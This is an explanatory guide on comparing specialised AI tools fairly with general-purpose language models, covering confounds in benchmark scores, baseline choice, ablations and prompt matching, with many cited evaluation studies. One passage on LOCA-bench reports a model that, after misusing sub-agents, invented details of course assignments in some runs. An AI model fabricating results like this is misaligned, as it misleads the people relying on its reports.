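# How to compare a specialised AI tool fairly with general-purpose language models

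## What a benchmark score mixes together

A specialised AI tool is a system for one domain or task, such as answering doctors' questions, searching case law or repairing software. Many of these tools contain a large language model, often one that anybody can also use through a general chat service. The maker adds instructions, a document collection, software and a series of fixed steps, then publishes a test on which the tool outscores a general-purpose model, meaning a language model offered for any task, without additions for a particular domain. Buyers and researchers tend to read such a result as evidence that the additions work. They may well work, but the higher score could also come from a newer model inside the tool, from three attempts at each question when the general-purpose model had one, or from luck.

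### Models, prompts and benchmarks

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every new token, the model computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one entry at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is why ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Decoding settings such as temperature make the choice more or less random, but commercial services still give varying output at the setting that should remove the randomness.

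The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents. Apart from the prompt, the model has only what training stored in its parameters. The same model can therefore perform very differently with the right page of a manual in its prompt than without it, even if a chart lists both results under one name.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case, the score is the share of questions that a system gets right. The score also depends on choices about which questions to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls these choices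 the "evaluation protocol". Protocols differ even for simple tests such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. In *why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries that run this test and found that no two used the same prompt and that the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

A run is one complete attempt by one system at one question. A baseline is the simpler system we compare the tool with. A tool that scores 70% is 20 points ahead of a plain model that scores 50% on the same questions, but only one point ahead of one that scores 69%.

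### What a specialised tool adds

The language model that a specialised tool calls is its underlying model, and everything around that model is the workflow. Research papers usually call the workflow a "harness" or "scaffold". Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness by three jobs that it repeats in a loop. It assembles the text that the model receives at each step. It carries out any action requested in the model's output, such as a database search, and records the result. It also applies the rule for when to stop. On this definition, a benchmark score always belongs to a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, makes the same point about the company's own products.

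A specialised tool's workflow commonly includes retrieval, which searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The workflow may also give the model access to software such as a calculator or a web browser, which the model uses by writing a request in an agreed format. Many workflows break a task into fixed steps, with a separate model call for each. Some also have a program or another model call check the answer at the end and send it back if it is faulty.

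The workflow around a model can do so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common configuration in which the harness performs every critical step and the model only fills slots in a template. The models tied in that configuration, but differences appeared once they had to handle the whole task, including submitting the final records. The tied scores therefore did not show that the models were equally good.

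### One question, two paths

An imaginary benchmark on drug dosing includes this question. A woman of 80 weighs 60 kilograms and has a serum creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre (a blood value that rises when the kidneys work poorly). She needs an antibiotic whose usual dose is 500 milligrams twice a day. Should she get (A) 500 milligrams or (B) 250 milligrams twice a day? The right answer is B, because the manufacturer recommends halving the dose when creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute, and hers is about 28.

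For the bare model, the evaluator sends the question with one added line that asks for a letter. The threshold of 30 and the clearance formula must both come from the model's training. The formula is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. Suppose the model omits the 0.85 on this run. Its estimate is then 33, which is above the threshold, so it answers A. On another run it may include the factor and answer B. The evaluator's script reads the letter and records a 0 or a 1.

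Now the same question goes to a specialised tool that uses the same model. The workflow first calls the model to turn the question into a search query. The search finds the manufacturer's dosing page, and the workflow pastes it into a second prompt with an instruction to use the calculator for any estimate of kidney function. The model writes a request with the patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine, the calculator returns 28.3, and the model answers B. The workflow repeats this last step twice, takes the majority answer, checks that it is a single letter and passes it to the script.

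The underlying model is the same in both cases, but only the tool's prompt includes the dosing page with the threshold. The tool also adds a calculator and a vote. If the evaluator pasted the dosing page into the bare model's prompt as well, some of the tool's lead might disappear. That part of the lead would have come from the page, not from the calculator or the vote.

Extra steps can also do harm. The search may find the page for a different drug, or the model may write its request in a format that the workflow rejects. Wang and colleagues observed the second failure when they hid software tools behind a search function to save space in the prompt. One model found the tools but called them by name instead of through the required command, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculation tasks. The model used three times as many tokens for the same score.

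### What a gap between two scores can contain

Suppose that on the whole dosing benchmark the tool scores 78% and a general-purpose model 60%. The 18 points can come from any of the following, and usually from several of them:

- The tool may call a newer or stronger underlying model than the one in the baseline.
- The workflow may help, through its calculator, its division of the task into steps or its checks, and this is normally the effect that the maker wants to show.
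- The tool's prompt may contain information that the baseline's prompt lacks, from a dosing page down to a plain statement of the answer format.
- The tool may make several attempts at each question and keep the best or the most frequent answer.
- The developers may have adjusted the tool on the test questions themselves, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out what a model can do.
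- The scoring rule may favour one side, for instance if the script accepts "B" but not "250 mg twice daily".
- Chance may favour one side, both in the random draws behind each answer and in which questions the benchmark happens to include.

The steps in the sections below remove these causes one by one, or measure them where removal is impossible.

The first two are easy to confuse, and both can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that coding agent scores under a single harness rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4o as the model, scores ranged from 23.2% under one harness to 38.8% under another. These models are now old, but a later one shows a similar spread. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench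 Pro of 45.9% under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Claude Code is a general coding product, so two systems with the same model can differ by nearly ten points without any added domain knowledge.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five general agent harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split the variation in average scores into four parts. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs of the same setup for 18%. The remaining 12% came from interaction between model and harness, meaning that some harnesses suited some models better than others.

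Because of interaction, there may be no single figure for how much "the workflow" adds. Invented scores for the dosing benchmark illustrate this.

| Underlying model | Without the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 72% |
| Newer model | 74% | 78% |

The workflow adds 12 points to the older model and 4 to the newer one. In the medical study's terms, the score of 78 is the overall mean of 71, plus 5 for the newer model, plus 4 for the workflow, minus 2 because the newer model gains less from the workflow than the older one. A maker who publishes only the 78 and the 60 reports an 18-point lead, but a user who already has the newer model would gain only 4 points.

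Some evidence suggests that real tools behave like this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the advantage of complex harnesses over a minimal one generally shrinks as models get stronger. The advantage does not always shrink steadily, though. In a comparison across DeepSeek models, the fuller harness helped the early DeepSeek-R1 only a little, helped mid-range models more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with the minimal one. A tool's lead over last year's model is therefore weak evidence that it will outperform this year's.

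One large study found that the workflow accounted for a far smaller share. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models under two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. In their statistical model of success, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. This probably conflicts less with the medical results than it appears to. Both harnesses in the science study were generic loops that pass requests and results back and forth, so switching between them could not produce much variance, whereas the medical study compared five finished products that differ in many ways. Neither study included a specialised tool with its own document collection and domain checks, so neither percentage can replace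 a direct test of such a tool.

The medical study also shows that much of the gap in scores can come from whether a system answers at all. On the calculation and record-search tasks, Wang and colleagues compared harnesses only on questions that every harness had answered, and in eight of ten cases the scores then differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54, and one harness often ran into the one-hour time limit. An unfinished run and a wrong dose both lower the headline score, although they need quite different fixes.

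Chance affects scores most when a benchmark is small or success is rare. In the medical study's hardest group of tasks, run-to-run variation made up 40% of the total variation, slightly more than the model's share. Epoch AI varied only the prompt and the temperature for one model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. That six-point range is about twelve of the benchmark's 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

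### Tools with no language model inside

Some specialised tools contain no language model. A statistical forecaster fits a formula to past figures and extends it, and a code scanner compares source code with a list of known flaws. Because these tools have no underlying language model to run on its own, an evaluator cannot measure what the workflow adds to one. Only the whole-system comparison makes sense, with each system given the same questions and scored the same way to see which does better and how much each costs to run.

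Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use motor racing to distinguish the two kinds of comparison. A test bench compares engines under set loads, while a lap time reflects the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, so a faster lap does not prove a better engine. A code scanner and a language model can only be compared in the second way, as whole systems. Most of the method below concerns tools with a language model inside, which can be compared in either way, though published results often blur the two. The other hazards apply to forecasters and scanners too. For example, a forecaster whose developers chose its formula by looking at the test period has the same unfair advantage as a prompt tuned on the test questions.

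## Decide what the comparison must show and choose the baselines

The evaluator should decide which claim the comparison must support before choosing which systems to run, because one pair of scores seldom supports more than one claim. A lead of 18 points over a general-purpose model can mean that the tool contains a better model, that it is the better product as a whole, or that its workflow adds something to the model inside it. A hospital choosing between two subscriptions needs to know which product answers better, and the reason hardly matters. If the hospital already pays for a good general-purpose model, it needs to know what the tool's workflow would add to that model. Researchers who publish a new agent design are also claiming that their design adds something to the underlying model.

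### Three claims and what each requires

Zhu and colleagues propose that the evaluator draw a boundary around the thing being compared, which they call the candidate. What lies inside the boundary may differ between the two sides, but everything outside it has to be the same or equivalent, unless the evaluator deliberately varies it over conditions declared in advance. Any other difference is a confound, a rival explanation for the gap in results. In their example, two language models score 62 and 58 on an agent benchmark. If both ran in the same agent program, the four-point gap reflects the difference between the models under that program. If each ran in an agent that its developers had tuned separately, the gap reflects the difference between two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model.

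When the claim is that one model is better than another, the candidate is the model, so both models need the same prompts, tools, memory handling, retry rules, budget and scorer. The result applies to that workflow and may not hold for others. Zhu and colleagues also warn against using a commercial agent designed around one of the models as the common workflow, because a rival model's score would then partly depend on how well it works with that agent.

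If the claim is that a whole system is better, the system being tested includes everything its maker controls, from the underlying model to the rules for retrying a failed search. Only the tasks, the scoring, and the limits on resources and outside access have to be the same for every system. One maker can fairly use a newer model than its competitor, but you can't tell from a win alone what caused it.

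Zhu and colleagues' rule also covers the claim that a workflow adds something to its model, although they don't describe this type of claim. The candidate here is the workflow, so the model is outside the boundary and both sides must use the same version of it. Choosing what to compare the workflow with is difficult because even a bare model needs some program around it, which can be anything from a one-line script to a full coding agent. The measured value of the workflow depends heavily on which program is chosen.

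None of these comparisons alone shows that a candidate would keep its lead with a smaller budget or a changed document collection. Zhu and colleagues treat that as a question of robustness. To answer it, the evaluator runs the same candidates under each condition and reports the range of scores.

### Six baselines in order

The first baseline below gives the underlying model the least help, and each later one adds more. The example is the drug-dosing tool from the previous section, with its search, calculator, vote and final check.

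1. The bare underlying model receives the question and at most a line asking for an answer in a certain form. It must be the same version that the tool calls. If the tool beats it, a better model cannot be the reason.
2. The same model with a matched prompt also receives the task information and format instructions that the tool's prompts contain. A remaining lead cannot come from the tool's side alone having been told what the task and the scoring script require.
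3. The same model with the same tools can search the manufacturers' dosing pages and use the calculator, but follows no fixed order of steps, takes no vote and has no final check. This rules out the possibility that access to the documents and the calculator explains the whole lead.
4. The plain-agent baseline runs the same model in a default, general agent program such as Codex or Claude Code, with no domain-specific additions. Such programs already let a model plan, run code, read error messages and try again. A tool that still leads has gained something that an ordinary agent loop does not provide.
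5. The tool with one component removed keeps everything else unchanged. Researchers call this an ablation. Without it, the evaluator may know that the package helps but not whether the vote, say, contributes anything.
6. The strongest current general-purpose model should run in the same plain agent, whether or not the tool uses that model. This run cannot isolate the workflow. It rules out a different disappointment, which is that the tool only beats models its customers have already replaced.

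The plain agent usually has its own web search and command line but, unlike the third baseline, lacks a licensed document collection. If such a collection is the tool's main asset, the evaluator should do a second run with the plain agent connected to it. Otherwise the evaluator would credit the tool's workflow with gains that come from the documents.

Ablations can also mislead when components overlap. Suppose the dosing tool's calculator and its final check catch the same arithmetic mistakes. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still catches them, and a careless reader would conclude that both are useless. The components' separate effects therefore need not add up to the effect of the whole package.

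An evaluator who can run only two baselines should usually choose a plain agent with the tool's own model and a plain agent with the strongest current model. The first tests whether the specialised workflow adds enough to justify using it, and the second tests whether a customer would be better off buying a newer model instead of the tool.

### A worked example with two models

Suppose the maker of a contract-review tool replaces its underlying model and advertises a score of 68%, against 50% for a general-purpose model. The 50% is the old model's score without any workflow. The table below shows the scores for the old and new models, each with and without the workflow.

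| | Bare model | Inside the tool | Gain from the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| New model | 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| Gain from the new model | 14 points | 6 points | |

The advertised 18-point gain is the difference between the old model alone and the new model inside the tool, which are at opposite corners of the table. If the model is changed first, that adds 14 points and the workflow then adds 4, but if the workflow is added first, it adds 12 and the new model then adds 6. Both orders add up to 18, so the total doesn't show how much the workflow contributed. As with the dosing tool, only the 4 points matter to a customer who already has the new model.

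The interaction is the difference between the two workflow gains: (68 − 64) − (62 − 50) = −8 percentage points. If the gains from the workflow and the new model had added up, the tool would have scored 50 + 12 + 14 = 76% with the new model, rather than 68%. The gains overlap, perhaps because the new model no longer makes some of the mistakes that the workflow's checks used to catch.

All four runs are needed to calculate the interaction. The missing run is often the new model on its own, even though it is the easiest of the four to do because it needs no access to the tool. Here, that run scores 64%. A reader who sees only the other three scores, 50%, 62% and 68%, will naturally credit the workflow with 12 points and the new model with 6.

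Scores also have less room to rise near the top of the percentage scale, so a shrinking gain may reflect that limit. One check is to convert the scores to odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The workflow multiplies the old model's odds by 1.63, from 1.00 to 1.63, and the new model's by only 1.20, from 1.78 to 2.13, so the overlap appears on this scale too. It would not appear if the workflow took a new model from 90% to 94%, which is also a 4-point gain but multiplies the odds by 1.74, slightly more than the 12-point gain on the old model.

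### How much general workflows differ

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger version of this design. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of three workflows and five models. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

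The simplest workflow was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the planner-actor-rater workflow, the same model drafts a plan, carries it out and judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor workflow, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out under a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy on the harder questions and leaves out runs that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's API. That exclusion matters for the Claude models and belongs with the scoring rules.

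| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The gap between the best and the worst workflow is 28 points for Opus, 26 for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet, 17 for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. Noise alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, so a small one like GPT-5.5's may be partly chance. None of the three workflows contains domain knowledge. If general agents can differ by this much with the same model, the choice of plain agent can matter more than the specialised additions under test.

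Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the workflow. The results on the easier questions fit this prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of all, so Starace rejected it.

The workflows did not have the same tools, which weakens that rejection. The ReAct agent had a full web browser, while the other two had a web search service and a text editor. Any comparison with the ReAct column therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. The two planning workflows did have identical tools. From Starace's counts, the difference between them is 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Almost all of Opus's 28-point gap is therefore between setups with different tools, whereas Haiku's 26-point gap is between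 setups with the same tools. Among the Claude models, the comparison with identical tools is consistent with Starace's original prediction. It does not establish the prediction, because it was not a registered test and covers only two workflows, both of which begin with a plan.

### Specialised tools against plain agents

In cybersecurity, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) compared plain agents with published specialised tools in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They used the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 web-security challenges in isolated containers. A system solves a challenge only if it recovers a hidden random string. They first ran three general coding agents through the whole benchmark twice each, all with GPT-5 and the same cost limit. Codex solved 70 challenges both times, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

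Codex, the strongest, then served as the baseline for two specialised tools. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agent roles, had a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex's average of 67.3%. PentestGPT V2, which adds structured memory and a search over possible lines of attack, had a published score of 85.0% with GPT-5.2. Codex scored 79.8% with that model, 5.2 points lower, a difference of between five and six challenges.

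If Dhakal and colleagues had chosen Pi instead, MAPTA's lead would have been almost 27 points. The tool would have been no better, but its workflow would have seemed to contribute nearly three times as much. An evaluator should therefore try more than one plain agent and report the strongest.

The leads of 9.6 and 5.2 points are only rough estimates. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised tools' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the tools. The budgets were also unequal, and about 40 of the challenges needed local repairs before they would run, so the two sides were not tested on exactly the same benchmark.

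Which general agent serves as the baseline matters in other fields too. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on moving software between two machine-learning libraries, from PyTorch to JAX. Three general agents running on Claude Opus 5 scored 0.622, 0.649 and 0.676 on its 63 tasks, and a specialised workflow called Twinharness scored 0.723. Twinharness leads the best general agent by 0.047 and the weakest by 0.101. Either lead can be attributed to the workflow only if Twinharness runs on the same model.

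A model company's own agent program is often the most demanding baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues re-analysed scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index of agent results, and speculate that companies gain by training a model inside the agent program they sell with it. If so, an evaluator who wants to know what a specialised workflow adds to a Claude model should compare the workflow with the same model running in Claude Code, because customers can buy that combination. Claude Code would be a poor common workflow for deciding whether Claude or GPT is the better model, for the reason Zhu and colleagues give.

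### The same package on two models

*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a real example from materials science that is close to the invented table. It tested agents that run quantum-mechanical simulations of materials with the program Quantum ESPRESSO. The near-bare agent was a simple loop with four generic functions: write a file, run a command, read the output and submit a result. The engineered package added structured simulation tools, checks on input files, a store of domain knowledge, a helper for calculations that fail to converge and a final verifier. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 under the same limits on steps and time.

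The hardest task was calculating a material's elastic tensor, which describes how it resists being stretched or sheared. The package raised DeepSeek's score from 0.18 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus went from 0.62 to 0.59, a difference that could be due to chance. The interaction is therefore −0.25. Liu and colleagues traced much of DeepSeek's low baseline to a sign error in the analysis code it wrote. The package prescribes a fixed procedure that would prevent this error, but Opus didn't make the error even without the package.

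The package helped both models on other tasks. It raised scores on electronic-structure tasks by 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.11 for Opus, and on one group of magnetic materials by 0.17 for each. On the easiest tasks, both agents already scored around 0.9 or more, which left little room to improve. Depending on the task and the model, a maker could truthfully advertise a gain of 0.22 or no gain from the same package.

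These scores come from runs that accumulated while the researchers were still changing the test system, and for some tasks they kept the best of several attempts. In a cleaner rerun on 100 fixed tasks, with DeepSeek on both sides, the near-bare agent scored 0.71 and the package scored 0.88. This supports the claim that the package as a whole helps DeepSeek, but it doesn't show which part helps, because the researchers compared complete packages. The one component they switched on and off separately, a memory of earlier runs, made no detectable difference on 21 tasks, though a test that small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

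### When the workflow lowers the score

A specialised workflow can also make a model perform worse. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of them (94.9%) in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, but only 20 (51.3%) at the same reasoning setting in CORE-Agent, a workflow made for this benchmark. That difference is far too large to put down to chance. However, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 (92.3%) in Claude Code.

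Part of the difference comes from how the agents found their answers, which the run logs record. Many tasks ask for a number that appears both in the code's output and in a figure. GPT-5.4 almost always worked from the output in Codex, reading a rendered figure in only 1% of runs, but it read one in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. Reading a figure worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code. Across all the models, agents that repaired the original code succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote it from scratch. CORE-Agent repaired code less often than Codex.

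Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points when both run inside CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by less than three points, or one task, when each runs in its own company's agent.

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, found a smaller loss with a commercial framework. Their tasks require an agent to search through material such as emails, course pages and spreadsheets, and the researchers can lengthen the material without changing the task. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of tasks in a simple ReAct loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's own Claude Agent framework. The framework lets a model start copies of itself, called sub-agents, to work on parts of the task. Opus started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, filled its context with their useless reports and then had to do the work itself. In some runs it eventually invented details of course assignments.

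Zeng and colleagues also added single components to the simple loop, which is an ablation in reverse. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the same length.

| Added component | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Notice of how much context remains | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for storing notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling several tools from one piece of code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

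Two of the additions helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but hurt DeepSeek, while the third helped all three models. There were only 75 tasks at this length, so DeepSeek's fall from 10.7% to 8.0% is a difference of two tasks and may be chance. The gain from calling tools through code is more convincing, since DeepSeek solved 18 tasks with it, up from 8.

Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in the leaderboard data, which cover 18 models. On GAIA, switching from a general workflow to a research-oriented one improved some models and hurt others. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a workflow that has the model debug its own code consistently helped. Claude Opus analysed the data under their direction, and they call the work a first pass. Still, like the controlled studies, their results show that a workflow that helps one model may not help another.

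### Outdated baselines

An old baseline can make the tool look better than it is, even when the comparison is otherwise fair. The XBOW results show how quickly a baseline can become outdated. Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex as it was and changed only the model and the cost limit. Codex's average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. MAPTA with GPT-5 scored 9.6 points higher than Codex with the same model, but 15 points lower than Codex with GPT-5.5. The higher cost limit explains little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges within the limit originally set for GPT-5.

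The second figure matters to a customer choosing between MAPTA as published and Codex with GPT-5.5. But MAPTA might also score higher with GPT-5.5, so the figure does not show that MAPTA's workflow has become useless. To find out, the evaluator would have to run both tools with GPT-5.5.

Published evaluations often use old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and examined the full text of 4,766 of them. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, slightly less than one model generation, which the study defines as 12 points. The gap was widening by about four points a year. In papers from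 the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The size of the median gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts state when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable model score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Under other assumptions about the delay, the overall median gap ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points. The audit covers evaluations of all kinds and does not separately analyse the baselines used for specialised tools. It is good evidence that readers should check the age of a baseline, but weaker evidence of how much a particular tool's lead would shrink.

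The evaluator should test the strongest available model shortly before publication and state the date of testing. The comparison should also include a baseline that uses the tool's own model. If the tool uses an older model and the only baseline is the newest one, a good workflow may appear to add nothing because the newer model's advantage offsets the workflow's benefit.

### Can model and workflow effects be separated at all?

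Nadgir and colleagues conclude from CORE-Bench that the effects of model and workflow "are not cleanly separable". The workflow limits which approaches are possible, and the model determines how well they are carried out. Identical scores can hide this interaction. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the tasks in both CORE-Agent and a general agent, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. On this view, it makes little sense to divide a score between the model and the workflow.

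The objection is correct that a single score cannot be divided into fixed shares. In the contract example, the workflow accounted for either 4 or 12 of the 18 points, depending on the order of the changes, and more data would not settle which figure is right. But an evaluator does not need fixed shares and can instead use a factorial design, which runs every model with every workflow, to measure how much the effect of one depends on the other.

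Starace tested whether a workflow's effect depends on the language model by comparing two statistical models. The first assumed that a given workflow multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for all five language models. The second allowed the factor to differ between them, which with three workflows takes (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8 extra terms. If the workflows had the same effect on every language model, the standard measure of improvement in fit would be around 8. It was 83 with all runs included, and chance would produce a value that high less than once in 10,000 times. Evaluators can therefore estimate and report the dependence that Nadgir and colleagues describe, but any confound in the design, including the unequal tools in the GAIA study, also affects the estimate.

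A factorial design cannot produce an average effect that holds for every model. On CORE-Bench, replacing the company's own agent with CORE-Agent lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 44 points and raised Opus 4.6's by about 8. The average is a loss of 18 points, which describes neither model. The evaluator should report the workflow's effect separately for each underlying model, and measure it again when the maker changes the model.

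## Write the baseline's prompts

The maker of a specialised tool may have spent months refining its prompt, while the baseline often gets a single sentence written in a minute. If the tool then scores higher, part of its lead may come from instructions that anyone could paste into a general-purpose model.

### Identical, matched or equally tuned prompts

An evaluator can give every system the same prompt, give each system the same information in wording that suits it, or spend equal effort tuning a separate prompt for each.

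Using the same prompt for every system is right when the claim is that one model is better than another inside a fixed workflow. It also suits a comparison of finished products whose users would all type the same question. Readers can check it easily because there is only one prompt to read.

To find out what a workflow adds to its model, the evaluator should normally give the baseline a matched prompt. To write one, the evaluator goes through the tool's prompts line by line and decides which lines the baseline needs too. Zhu and colleagues distinguish instructions that come from the benchmark from material that belongs to the workflow. Every system should get the benchmark's instructions, such as a required output format or the rules of a simulated customer-service role. Worked examples, planning routines and advice on recovering from errors belong to the workflow, and in a comparison of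 complete systems each maker may keep its own.

Expert hints are harder to classify. Suppose the dosing tool's prompt includes a reminder that the formula for kidney function has a correction for women. The maker can fairly count that reminder as part of the product, and a hospital choosing between two products has no reason to object. But if the maker claims that the search, the calculator and the final check improve the answers, the baseline needs the same reminder. Running the baseline with and without the hints takes little extra work and shows how much of the tool's lead they account for.

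Equal tuning is appropriate when the evaluator wants to know how well each system can do for a user who puts some effort into using it. The evaluator can measure tuning effort in candidate prompts tried, practice questions used, hours or money. The practice questions must not come from the test. Outsiders rarely know how much effort went into a commercial tool, so exact equality may be impossible. In that case, the evaluator should put a fixed amount of effort into tuning the baseline and report how much.

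### How an identical prompt can favour one system

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the effect of expert hints on a geometry problem. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The specialised tool was ShinkaEvolve, a search program in which language models write code and repeatedly revise it. Its default prompt gives the best known sum, 2.635, suggests circles of different sizes, warns that a purely hexagonal pattern may not be best, and recommends particular optimisation software. Gideoni and colleagues also wrote a minimal prompt, which states the task and the required output and supplies a function for checking that a packing is valid.

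They ran ShinkaEvolve three times with each prompt and changed nothing else. In all three runs with the expert hints, it found the sum that its developers had reported. With the minimal prompt, it did so in only one. This is a large difference, but six runs are very few. If the hints had no effect, four successes spread at random over the six runs would include all three runs with hints one time in five.

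Gideoni and colleagues then gave the expert prompt to two much simpler programs. One uses a model to generate many independent solutions and keeps the best. The other shows the model a few earlier solutions before it generates new ones. Both did worse with the hints. The first program's best sum fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and the second's from 2.6359 to 2.621. Each figure is a single result, so part of the drop may be chance.

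Gideoni and colleagues explain this with invented numbers. Suppose half of one system's errors are type A and half are type B, while another system's errors are 30% type A, 20% type B and 50% type C. The advice "don't do A" can remove up to half of the first system's errors but at most 30% of the second's, and it may distract the second system from type C, its main problem. They suspect, though they call it speculation, that ShinkaEvolve's developers built up its hints this way, by watching it fail and adding a line each time.

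In the main comparison, which also held the budget equal, every system got the same minimal prompt, which left out most of the advice that could favour one side. But this doesn't show how well the systems do with good advice, which can help simple systems too. In an earlier version of the work, the program that draws independent solutions matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing once its prompt included a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly.

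### The medical history

Two well-known examples of the same problem come from medicine in 2023 and 2024, and involve models that are now obsolete. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model specially trained for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that a method called Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model itself.

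For each test question, Medprompt finds five similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, each with a step-by-step explanation written by GPT-4. It then runs the prompt five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most frequent answer. Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time and credited 3.4 points to the explanations, 2.2 to having any examples in the prompt and 2.2 to the vote, though these shares depend on the order of the additions.

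Medprompt shows that a general-purpose model can beat a specially trained one without any change to its parameters. People often cite it as proof that prompting alone can do this, but its retrieval and voting steps make it a small workflow, so the gain does not come from better wording alone. Med-PaLM 2 also used a workflow of this kind, with up to 44 model calls per question.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the use of identical prompts. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with worked examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9% with explanations it wrote itself. Both runs used five fixed examples and no vote. Using the clinicians' prompt for both models would have lowered GPT-4's score by about three points.

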